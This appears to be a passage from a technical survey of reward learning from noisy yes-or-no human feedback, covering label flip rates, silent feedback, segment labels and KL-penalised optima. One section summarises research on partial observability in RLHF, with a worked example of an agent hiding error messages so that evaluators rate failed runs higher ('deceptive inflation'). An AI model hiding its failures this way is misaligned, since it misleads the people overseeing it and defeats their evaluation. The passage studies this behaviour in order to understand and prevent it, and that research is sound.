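The analysis so far assumes that the two flip rates are the same for every answer. Pan and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for feedback on language models. Raters can easily see when an answer misses an instruction, so they mostly label such answers correctly. Their labels vary more when an answer offers more sympathy but less practical help.

Suppose raters are asked to approve correct answers. One answer is wrong but flatters the user, and careful raters who checked the facts would approve it only 20% of the time. Hurried raters rarely reject it when careful raters would approve it, but they approve it half of the time when careful raters would reject it. Another answer is correct but unwelcome. Careful raters would approve it 80% of the time, but hurried raters often reject it because they dislike what it says.

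| Answer | True approval rate | μ | ν | Observed approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but flattering | 20% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.50 = 59% |
| Correct but unwelcome | 80% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 53% |

The wrong answer has the higher observed approval rate. It ranks first in roughly four out of five samples with 100 labels per answer, and in practically every sample with 10,000, so collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong order.

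No quantity of such labels can reveal the reversal. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes and that the true approval rates are 59% and 53%. Every possible set of labels is then as probable as it was in the original case. A developer who looks only at the labels therefore has no reason to prefer either explanation, even though the first answer is better under one and worse under the other.

The same construction works for any observed rate q and any proposed true rate p strictly between 0 and 1. If p is below q, μ = 0 and ν = (q − p)/(1 − p) work. If p is above q, ν = 0 and μ = (p − q)/p work. In both cases, the flip rates sum to less than 1 and produce exactly q. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example in which an observed rate of 70% could come from an item that is certainly positive, with both flip rates at 0.3, or from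 one that is positive with probability 0.7, with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.233.

Some variation in flip rates does less damage. If the flip rates depend only on the prompt and sum to less than 1, answers to the same prompt keep their order by approval rate, although answers to different prompts may not. If each answer's two flip rates are equal and below one half, its observed approval rate is above 50% exactly when its true rate is, even if flip rates are much higher for some answers than for others. The flattering answer meets neither condition, because its labelling errors depend on the answer itself and nearly all of them are in its favour.

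### Information that can reveal the reversal

A developer could get clean labels for some answers by paying people with time and reliable references to label them without mistakes. Ten such labels on each of the two answers would put the correct one ahead more than 99% of the time, whereas 10,000 hurried labels on each put the wrong one ahead. Clean labels on these answers help with other answers only if a model can learn a pattern in the flip rates, such as higher ν for flattery, from a few cases and apply it to the rest. Pan and colleagues use a small clean set in this way to estimate each answer's flip rates.

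*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the corrected loss still works if the developer estimates μ and ν for each answer and uses those values. The estimates need not be perfect. If the developer takes ν for the flattering answer to be 0.45 or 0.55 instead of 0.50, the answer's estimated true rate becomes 28% or 10% instead of 20%, still far below the correct answer's.

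*Bounds on the flip rates.* Suppose the developer knows only that neither flip rate exceeds ε for any answer, with ε below one half. An answer with observed rate q then has a true rate between

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) and q/(1 − ε),

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. With a bound of 0.1, an observed 59% means a true rate between 54% and 66%, and an observed 53% means one between 48% and 59%. The ranges overlap, so the order remains open. In general, such a bound settles the order of two answers only if their observed rates differ by more than ε. Here the developer would need to know that flips occur less than 6% of the time, and in the example they do not. A bound that did hold, such as 0.5 for ν and 0.35 for μ, would allow the flattering answer a true rate anywhere from 18% to 91%.

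*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists assumptions that researchers use when label noise varies from item to item, including that flip rates are bounded and that the noise on an item depends on its parts. Each assumption has to come from knowledge of how people make mistakes, because the noisy labels alone fit many flip rates.

*Repeated expert labels.* Sometimes every rater is trying to report the same fact, such as whether an answer is correct. Suppose that three experts each label many answers of the flattering kind, that 20% of these answers are correct, and that the experts make mistakes independently of one another at the rates in the table. Now p stands for the share of correct answers. The chances that one given expert approves, that two given experts both approve, and that all three approve are

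m₁ = p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)ν,

m₂ = p(1 − μ)² + (1 − p)ν²,

m₃ = p(1 − μ)³ + (1 − p)ν³.

In the example these are 0.59, 0.38 and 0.27. If 59% of the answers were correct and nobody made mistakes, the experts would always agree and all three numbers would be 0.59. Three equations are enough to solve for p, μ and ν, whereas two labels per answer give only m₁ and m₂. A second solution swaps correct and incorrect, but its flip rates sum to 1.45, so the developer can rule it out by assuming that experts are right more often than not.

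Liu and colleagues prove that three such labels are necessary and sufficient in general. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) reach the same number for two classes and show that C classes require 2C − 1 labels per item. To avoid paying for extra labels, they generate them from the labels on similar items. This assumes that people label similar items similarly, and a flattering wrong answer may closely resemble a correct one.

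The result requires all the labels to share a single true answer. If people have different tastes and each person labels according to their own, three labels from three people behave like independent draws with the same approval rate. Then m₂ = m₁² and m₃ = m₁³, and the extra labels provide no information about mistakes. Repeated labels from the same person would provide that information if each mistake is independent of the last.

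Independence can also fail when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct. All raters approve these, along with the same half of the wrong answers, and reject the rest. The three labels on each answer then always agree, so the equations give flip rates of zero and an estimate that 60% of answers are correct. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses noisy labels for three different categories of the same item in place of three labels for one category, and its proof also requires those labels to be independent given the truth. Experts help most if they have different training or check different sources, because their mistakes are then less likely to coincide.

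### Evaluators who cannot see everything

A careful evaluator can also give a misleading label because they cannot see everything that happened. A chatbot may read web pages that the user never opens, and a software agent may run commands that do not appear in its log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF does in this situation.

In their model, the AI system goes through a sequence of states, and the evaluator sees only an observation of each. The sequence has a return, which is the sum of the rewards along it. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened, works out the average return under that belief, and compares two sequences by these averages. If G(s) is the true return of a sequence s, o is what the evaluator sees of it, and B(s′ given o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to each possible sequence s′, the believed return is

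G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ given o) · G(s′).

Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything that happens. Suppose they see only part of it, and a given sequence of states always produces the same observations. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns G_obs, the return evaluators infer from what they see, up to an added constant, instead of the true return G. Reinforcement learning on G_obs favours policies whose behaviour looks good to the evaluator.

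In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install software and can add an instruction that hides error messages. An evaluator who finds no message in the log does not know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a success is worth 5, not trying 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6. Half of the attempts succeed, and a success looks the same with or without the hiding instruction. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average without the instruction and −0.5 with it.

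If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, the believed return of an empty log is 0.3 × (−6) = −1.8. That is better than the −4 of a visible error, so the attempt that hides errors appears to be worth (5 − 1.8)/2 = 1.6, compared with 0.5 for the honest attempt. Training therefore favors the attempt that hides errors. An evaluator who thought an empty log had more than a two-thirds chance of meaning a hidden failure would prefer the honest attempt.

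Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its average believed return are both higher. The reference policy here is one that is optimal for the true return, not the pre-training copy used in the RLHF penalty. In the numerical example, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 2.1. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

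The other failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up true return to correct an evaluator's underestimate. A policy shows overjustification relative to a reference policy if its average underestimation error (the amount by which G exceeds G_obs) and its average true return are both lower. In Lang and colleagues' example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long log 4, and skipping the task 0. An evaluator who thinks an empty log means success only 40% of the time will value it at 2. The evaluator values the long log at 4, so training favours it even though a quiet success is worth more.

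Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover the ways hidden information leads RLHF away from the best policy, if each sequence always produces the same observation. A policy that is optimal for G_obs but not for G must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is optimal for G but not for G_obs.

The theorem concerns comparisons, although Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the system read. It also applies to approvals if an evaluator approves with probability σ(β(G_obs(s) − t)) and the developer uses the log-odds of approval, β(G_obs(s) − t), as the reward. Here t is the approval threshold and β measures how consistent the evaluator's judgments are. Training then has the same optimal policies as in Lang and colleagues' model. This holds even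 if the threshold varies with the prompt, because the policy does not control which prompts arrive.

If the developer instead uses the probability of approval as the reward, the optimal policies can differ from those for G_obs even when the evaluator sees everything, because average approval probability and average return can rank policies differently. The theorem then no longer guarantees one of the two named failures. Outputs that look alike to the evaluator still get the same approval rate, however different they are, so more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

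Modelling evaluators' beliefs may not correct for what they cannot see, even if the developer knows those beliefs exactly. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent added the hiding instruction. Suppose an evaluator who sees a success thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent added the instruction. Raising the return of successes with the instruction by 9 and lowering the return of those without it by 1 does not change the return the evaluator expects, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The evaluator's labels stay the same, but the best policy under the new returns may hide errors.

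In other cases, such as the example with the long log, knowing the evaluators' beliefs does resolve the problem. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of four settings, and a version that accounted for the beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels had left the return ambiguous. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to know, so Lang and colleagues also suggest other remedies, such as mixing cheap labels with expensive ones from evaluators who see everything, or letting evaluators question the system about what they missed.

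### Silence

Many products record only approvals. A user copies an answer or presses a heart, and otherwise leaves no label. The feedback propensity is the probability that a person leaves any label on an output. If that probability is e for those who approve of an answer, the developer observes an approval with probability

q = e × p.

An observed rate of 0.1% could mean that half of users approve and 1 in 500 of those says so, or that 1 in 500 approves and half of those say so. Swapping the approval rate with the propensity, the chance that a user who approves says so, leaves the data unchanged. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits one network for approval and another for propensity, and its total loss would stay the same if the two networks swapped outputs.

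The flip-rate equation also covers missing approvals if the developer treats silence as disapproval. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of labels that flip in only one direction. Here ν is 0, because silence is never recorded as an approval, and μ is 1 − e.

If e is the same for every answer, the answers keep their order but their log-odds change a lot. With e at 0.002, answers with true approval rates of 50%, 90% and 99% have observed rates of 0.1%, 0.18% and 0.198%. The log-odds gap between the first two falls from 2.2 to 0.59, and the gap between the last two from 2.4 to 0.10. When feedback is this rare, the log-odds are almost equal to log e + log p, so an answer that everyone approves scores only 0.69 higher than one that half of people approve.

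If the share of approvals that get recorded varies between answers, the answer that more users approve can have the lower observed approval rate. For example, if copying is the recorded sign of approval, users may often copy a useful piece of code but rarely copy a comforting reply, however much it helped them. Suppose 60% of users approve the code and 1% of those copy it, while 90% approve the reply and 0.2% of those copy it. The observed approval rate is then 0.6% for the code and 0.18% for the reply.

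### Assumptions that separate approval from propensity

The same problem arises when doctors record only confirmed diagnoses, or when people bookmark only some of the pages they like. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) states that the two factors cannot in general be separated. A developer can separate them by making one of several assumptions.

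The simplest assumption is that every user who approves of an answer leaves a label, so that e, the share of approving users who do so, is 1 and a missing label means disapproval. This is hard to defend when only one answer in a thousand gets a heart. A weaker assumption is that e is the same for every answer. An answer's true approval rate is then its observed rate q divided by e, but the developer still has to find e. Bekker and Davis (2018) describe two ways to do this in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. One is to label a small random sample of the data to estimate the overall approval rate, then divide the overall observed rate by that estimate to get e. The other is to assume that some identifiable group of answers has an approval rate of 100%, so that the group's observed rate equals e. If that observed rate is 0.2%, an answer with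 an observed rate of 0.1% has a true approval rate of 50%. If the group's real approval rate were only 80%, e would be 0.25% and the other answer's true approval rate would be 40%.

A developer may also know how e varies. Bekker and Davis give the example of a hospital that decides whom to test by a fixed protocol. A chatbot company could create a similar situation by asking randomly chosen users for a label, as long as nearly all of them respond. If only some respond, and whether they do depends on whether they liked the answer, the problem returns.

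When e varies in an unknown way, Bekker and Davis assume that it depends on only some features of an item. For a chatbot, these might be the topic and the type of device. The developer can then group the answers by topic and device, so that e is constant within each group, and estimate it separately for each one. This requires every group to include some answers that all users approve. Bekker and Davis give the example of classifying web pages as commercial or not, where any page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial. But few features of a chatbot's answer guarantee that everyone will approve it.

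Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that approval and propensity each follow a logistic curve in the measured features, with different coefficients. They prove that the observed rates then determine both curves, but not which one describes approval and which describes propensity. To tell them apart, the developer needs more information, for example that factual accuracy affects approval more than it affects button pressing. Furmańczyk and colleagues do this by assuming that the coefficients for approval are larger in total size.

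These results rely on restricting the shapes of the two curves, and a reward model built on a large neural network has no such restriction. As Bekker and Davis note, a propensity of 1 everywhere, together with a classifier that predicts the observed labels, always fits the data perfectly. Their training method therefore lowers the estimated propensity slightly at every step to favour solutions in which some items are certainly positive. This preference comes from the assumption about certainty, and more labels of the same kind would not have produced it.

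### Changing the share of approvals in the training data

The team working with Meta's hearts raised the share of records with a heart from 0.1% to 10%. Keeping a random fraction k₁ of the records with an approval and a random fraction k₀ of those without multiplies each answer's odds, q/(1 − q), by k₁/k₀. Here that ratio is (1/9)/(1/999) = 111, so every log-odds score rises by log 111, or about 4.7.

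If the reward is the estimated probability, the shift can change which policy looks best. Answers with observed rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% have rates of 10%, 53% and 85% in the new data. A policy that picks the worst or the best of these answers with equal probability averages 2.55% before the change, more than the 1% from always giving the middle answer. After the change it averages 48%, less than the middle answer's 53%. The developer can undo the shift by subtracting 4.7 from each log-odds score before converting it to a probability. This again gives only the product e × p, because discarding silent records does not separate e from p.

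The shift is the same for every answer only if the developer keeps the same fraction of approvals and the same fraction of other records throughout. Suppose approvals make up 0.1% of the records on one topic and 1% on another, and the developer raises both to 10%. The log-odds rise by 4.7 on the first topic and by 2.4 on the second, so part of the difference between the topics disappears. The order of answers to the same prompt and the gaps between their log-odds don't change.

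When a product has both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down and the developer ignores unlabeled answers, differences in how often users leave labels have a similar effect. If approving users leave a label with probability e₊ and disapproving users with probability e₋, the log-odds of approval among the labels are the true log-odds plus log(e₊/e₋). Suppose 80% of users approve of an answer, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely as satisfied users to label it. Approvals then make up only 57% of the labels. If the ratio e₊/e₋ is the same for every answer, all the log-odds shift equally and the differences between answers stay the same, but if the ratio varies, the order of the answers can reverse. For example, suppose 70% of users approve of a second answer, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to label it. Approvals would make up 70% of its labels, so it would rank above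 the first answer.

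## One label for a long sequence of actions

A software agent may take hundreds of actions and then get a single +1 or −1 for the whole run. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes, where it is hard to score each movement but easy to check at the end whether the clothes are folded. Developers can also divide a run into segments and label each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for self-driving cars, where annotators could give one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for crossing an intersection and another for parking. In both cases, the reward model has to estimate the rewards of many steps from a few labels.

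### Step rewards with the same totals

Suppose people approve a run with probability σ(G), where G is its return. Unlimited labels then determine the return of every run the agent can produce, but they may not determine the individual rewards. For example, suppose a robot's return is 5 when it boils water and pours it to make tea. The rewards for the two steps could be 0 and 5, or 3 and 2. If the robot's return is 0 when it boils the water and walks away, the reward for walking away must be 0 in the first case and −3 in the second.

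Changes of this kind are called potential shaping. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state s, and set it to 0 wherever a run ends. The reward for going from s to s′ by action a then becomes

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the tea example γ is 1, and the state with boiled water has a potential of 3. Each state's potential is added when a run reaches that state and subtracted when the run leaves it, so only the starting state's potential remains. If that potential is 0, no run's return changes.

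*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that the exact returns of all possible runs determine the rewards up to this kind of shaping and the rewards of steps that no run reaches. Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs determine slightly less. They also allow the starting states to share any potential, because it shifts every return equally.

This ambiguity does no harm if the developer wants the best policy for the same environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced potential shaping, proves that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It also proves that any other added reward can change them, unless one assumes more about the environment. The ambiguity can still cause trouble in a new environment, because the agent may reach steps that no labelled run contained.

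Labels can separate the rewards of different steps if runs combine the steps in different proportions. Suppose a run with two steps of type A and one of type B has a return of 7, and a run with one A and two Bs has a return of 8. Then A is worth 2 and B is worth 3. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use this idea for agents that observe the total reward of each run. They count how often each run takes each action in each state, then use least squares to find the step rewards that best fit the totals.

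### Why labels on long runs carry little information

Du and colleagues ask how much an agent gains from more labels per run. In their model, a run has H steps, divided into m segments of equal length. Each step has a reward between −r_max and r_max that depends only on the state and the action. The agent receives one label per segment, which is 1 with probability σ(sum of the segment's rewards) and 0 otherwise. The approval threshold is therefore zero for every segment. The agent uses the labels to learn the rewards and tries to get a high return.

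Their algorithm, SegBiTS, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a reward for every state and action to all the labels so far, by cross-entropy with a penalty on large values.
2. Add random noise to the fitted rewards, with more noise for actions that the agent has rarely tried.
3. Compute the best policy for these noisy rewards with a standard planning method.
4. Carry out one run with that policy and collect m new labels.

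The noise makes the agent try actions whose rewards are still uncertain. A second version of the algorithm also learns how actions change the state, which the basic version takes as known.

Du and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total return that the agent loses over K runs compared with the best policy. They prove that the regret of SegBiTS is at most of the order

exp(H·r_max/(2m)) · √K · (other factors),

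where the other factors grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, and logarithmically with K. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential. For any c between 0 and 1/2, there are tasks on which every algorithm, once K is large enough, has a regret of at least the order of

exp((1/2 − c)·H·r_max/m) · √(S·A·m·K),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Since c can be as small as one likes, the two exponents nearly match.

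In the table, H·r_max is 10. The last two columns give the approval rate of one segment when every step earns the maximum reward and when every step earns 10% less.

| Segments per run | exp(H·r_max/(2m)) | Approval, best run | Approval, 10% less reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 99.995% | 99.988% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 73.1% | 71.1% |

The logistic curve is almost flat at a total of 10, so evaluators approve nearly all runs, both the good and the better ones. Du and colleagues build their lower bound from similar tasks. The best action leads to a state that gives a reward of r_max at every step, the other actions lead to a state that gives slightly less, and evaluators approve nearly every run of either kind. To tell the two runs in the table apart with the same confidence, a developer needs about 60 times as many labels on whole runs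 as on fifths of runs. Since a run divided into fifths provides five labels, a developer who labels whole runs needs about 300 times as many runs.

The number of labels needed grows exponentially because the approval threshold stays at zero however good the agent becomes. If evaluators instead approved only runs with a return above about 9.5, they would approve 62% of runs with a return of 10 and 38% of runs with a return of 9, and a few dozen labels would be enough to distinguish them. Comparison labels avoid the problem in the same way, since under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer the better of these two runs 73% of the time.

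Du and colleagues also tested SegBiTS on a simulated task with 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps per run and a maximum reward of 0.5 per step. Over 30,000 runs, regret rose steeply as the number of labels per run fell from 20 to 1. The lower bound for a single label would apply to this task only after more than 10²¹ runs, so the experiment adds to what the theory shows.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to large environments in which a step's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its lower bound contains the full factor exp(H·r_max/(2m)), without the small loss c. The paper also lets the algorithm choose where to cut each run, and equal segments give the best guarantee. The regret bound contains the square root of a sum over segments. Each segment adds the inverse of the logistic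 curve's slope at that segment's largest possible total reward. With H·r_max at 10, five equal segments give a sum of about 48. One segment covering 60% of the run and four covering 10% each give about 426, nearly all of it from the long segment. These sums compare guarantees, so unequal segments could still work better in a particular task. People may also judge a natural unit, such as one parking manoeuvre, more reliably than an arbitrary fifth of a drive.

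### Labels that report the sum

Du and colleagues also analyse an agent that observes the sum of the rewards in each segment, plus random noise from every step. The number of segments, m, hardly affects regret in this setting. Their algorithm's regret is at most of the order S·A·√(HK), with m appearing only inside a logarithm, and no algorithm can do better than the order of √(S·A·H·K), which does not contain m. Dividing a run into five equal segments gives the agent five observations that each cover a fifth of the steps, and adding them together gives the same total, with the same noise, as a single observation of the whole run. In a small simulation with 3 states and 5 actions, regret stayed almost constant as the number of segments changed.

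The sums show that delay alone does not make the required number of runs grow exponentially. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) implies that having only two possible labels does not cause this growth either. Ren and Xie study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, each with one label whose average equals the run's return. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1, a yes-or-no label meets this condition when approval counts as H, disapproval counts as 0, and the approval rate is G/H. They prove that having one label per run, rather than a reward for every step, then increases the number of runs needed by a factor of H. The increase is only proportional to the run's length because the approval rate is a straight-line function of the return, which never flattens as the logistic curve does.

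This result requires the recorded runs to cover the actions that the best policy would take. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses a similar condition to convert data with only total rewards into data with step rewards, with an error that depends on the coverage. For agents that collect their own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that total rewards are almost as good as step rewards under a coverage condition, but exponentially worse in some other settings.

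Evaluators may also approve a run only if every step succeeds, as a user might with a program that either works or fails. Suppose an agent has two choices at each of 20 steps and only one sequence of choices succeeds. About one random run in a million gets an approval, and the disapprovals don't show which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that, for H steps, the number of recorded runs needed for learning can grow as 2^H, even if those runs cover every individual action well. For 20 steps, their bound means that at least about 260,000 runs are needed to bring the expected loss below one eighth of a success.

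### Maximising approval instead of return

Chatterji and colleagues also give the agent one label per run, with an approval rate that follows a logistic curve, but they set a different goal, which is to maximise the expected number of approvals. The two goals can favour different policies even when every reward is known exactly.

Suppose one policy always has a return of 1, and another has an even chance of 4 or −1. The second has the higher mean return, 1.5, but evaluators approve the first more often. They approve the sure return with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and the gamble with probability (0.98 + 0.27)/2 = 0.63. The curve σ flattens above zero, so raising the return from 1 to 4 increases approval by less than lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it. Below zero the curve gets steeper as the return rises, so a gamble can get more approval than a sure return even when its mean return is lower.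 Evaluators approve a sure return of −1 with probability 0.27, but they approve an even chance of 1 or −4, which has a mean return of −1.5, with probability 0.37.

The best policy for approval may therefore depend on what happened earlier in the run. If the last step offers a choice between 0 for certain and an even chance of 3 or −2, an agent that maximises return always gambles, because the gamble is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that maximises approval plays safe if it has already earned 1, because playing safe gives an approval rate of 0.73 and gambling gives 0.63, as in the example above. If it has lost 1, it gambles, because gambling gives an approval rate of 0.46 and playing safe gives 0.27.

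Chatterji and colleagues' main algorithm has to search over policies that use the whole history, whereas most planning methods assume that the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. The algorithm fits the logistic model to past labels, raises the estimated approval of runs it has little information about, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. The number of approvals it loses grows roughly as √N over N runs, but finding that policy may take too much computation. Under further assumptions, including that the features of a run add up over its steps, they give an efficient version whose losses grow as N^(2/3). Both bounds also contain a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the reward parameters, again because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. Du and colleagues avoid searching over history-dependent policies by using the labels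 to estimate step rewards and then maximising the return.

The right goal depends on what an approval means. If +1 means that the clothes are folded, and nothing else matters, the developer wants as many approvals as possible. If an approval is a rough sign of how much a run was worth, maximising approvals sacrifices value to avoid disapproval.

### A constant added to every step

So far the threshold has been zero, but a developer rarely knows its value. Suppose people label segments of L steps and approve each with probability σ(sum of rewards − t), where t is the threshold. Adding c to every step's reward and cL to t leaves every approval rate the same, so labels on segments of equal length cannot determine a constant that all steps share. Labels on whole runs of different lengths can determine it if people apply the same threshold to all of them, because the constant changes a long run's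 total reward more than a short run's. If people expect more from longer runs, these labels cannot determine the constant either.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a constant can reverse what an agent does. In its grid-world example, each step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy avoids the goal. The table compares an agent that reaches the goal in 5 steps with one that wanders for 20. In the last column, every run lasts 20 steps, and an agent that has reached the goal waits there, with an original reward of 0 per step.

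| Behaviour | Original return | 2 added per step, run ends at goal | 2 added per step, run always lasts 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | −5 | 5 | 35 |
| Wanders for 20 steps | −20 | 20 | 20 |

When all runs have the same length, the constant adds 40 to both returns and the direct route stays 15 ahead. Adding the constant is then potential shaping, with a potential of −c times the number of steps left, which rises by c at every step. If the agent can end the run after 5 steps, shaping would have to add an extra 15c to the last step's reward for the steps that never happen. A plain constant omits this term, so a positive one rewards the agent for prolonging the run. Researchers have seen agents loop for this reason when people reward them directly.

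A negative constant added to each step's reward can make the agent stop early. Suppose that each step of useful work is worth 0.5, and that strict evaluators judge ten-step segments against a threshold of 10. If a developer fits step rewards without a separate threshold, the fit subtracts a tenth of the threshold from each step, so the learned reward is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 per step. An agent that can end its run then maximizes its reward by stopping at once, even though each further step would be useful.

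Comparisons between segments of equal length have the same weakness, because the constant cancels. Knox and colleagues report that reward models fitted to such comparisons, whether from simulated or human preferences, performed catastrophically in grid worlds where runs could end early, unless a correction was added. They suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force all runs to the same length. They propose assuming that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available, instead of adding up rewards. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the best policies even when run lengths vary, because a constant that changed the best actions would also change the comparisons. The proposal requires evaluators to recognise good actions, which they are less likely to do in tasks where they have little expertise.

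## What reinforcement learning maximises once the reward is fitted

For a policy that writes one answer to each prompt, a short calculation gives the ideal result of training on a fitted reward. For a given prompt, training tries to make

J(π) = sum over y of π(y)·r(y) − β · sum over y of π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

as large as possible. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

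### The optimum under the penalty

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact proof. Define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into J makes π_ref cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · (KL divergence of π from π*).

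Z does not depend on π, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For two answers,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

With β at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e², or about 7.4. Real training only approximates this, because a change that suits one prompt also affects others and because developers stop after a limited number of steps.

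Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward of every answer to x multiplies each exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, an unknown threshold for each prompt therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The threshold does affect the policy if the developer first converts the log-odds into approval rates. Suppose two answers have log-odds of 0 and 1 when raters are strict, and of 3 and 4 when raters are lenient. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the log-odds reward gives the better answer a probability of 0.88 in both cases. Using the approval rate as the reward gives it 0.61 with strict raters and 0.51 with lenient ones, because the logistic curve is flatter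 between 3 and 4 than between 0 and 1.

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so changing the reward's unknown scale has the same effect as changing β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same point by absorbing β into the reward. If raters became twice as consistent, every log-odds score would double, and the policy would change as if the developer had halved β. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best corrects for the scale without having to know it. But if the spread of raters' judgments differs between prompts, one β cannot correct for it, and the policy moves further from the reference on prompts where raters agree closely, even if the improvement is worth no more there.

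### Same ranking, different policy

The approval rate, its logarithm and the log-odds rank answers in the same order, but they lead to different policies when used as the reward. The table gives the final probability of the better of two answers, with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer probability 0.5.

| Approval rates | Reward is the rate | Reward is the log of the rate | Reward is the log-odds |
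|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 99% and 90% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% and 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10% and 1% | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Changing β does not make the columns match. With the approval rate as the reward, getting 0.97 in the first row requires a β of about 0.084. The second row is then 0.75, compared with 0.99 when the log-odds are the reward.

With the log-odds as the reward, training multiplies an answer's old probability by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β), where p is the approval rate. Because the share of disapprovals is in the denominator, small changes in it have a large effect when it is close to zero. If approval rises from 99% to 99.9%, only nine more people in a thousand approve, but disapprovals fall by nine tenths and the odds of approval rise about tenfold. With a β of 0.5, that factor is squared, to about 102.

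Labelling mistakes matter just as much. If two answers have 1,000 labels each, with ten disapprovals for one and one for the other, two more disapprovals of the better answer, made by accident, cut the factor from 102 to 11. An answer with a true approval rate of 99.9% also has a 37% chance of getting no disapprovals in 1,000 labels. The log-odds of its own labels are then infinite, and its score stays finite only because the reward model pools similar answers.

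The same problem arises with comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an argument that near-certain preferences cause DPO to overfit and ignore the KL penalty. If people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry reward gap must be infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adds that the policy then overfits whatever the value of β.

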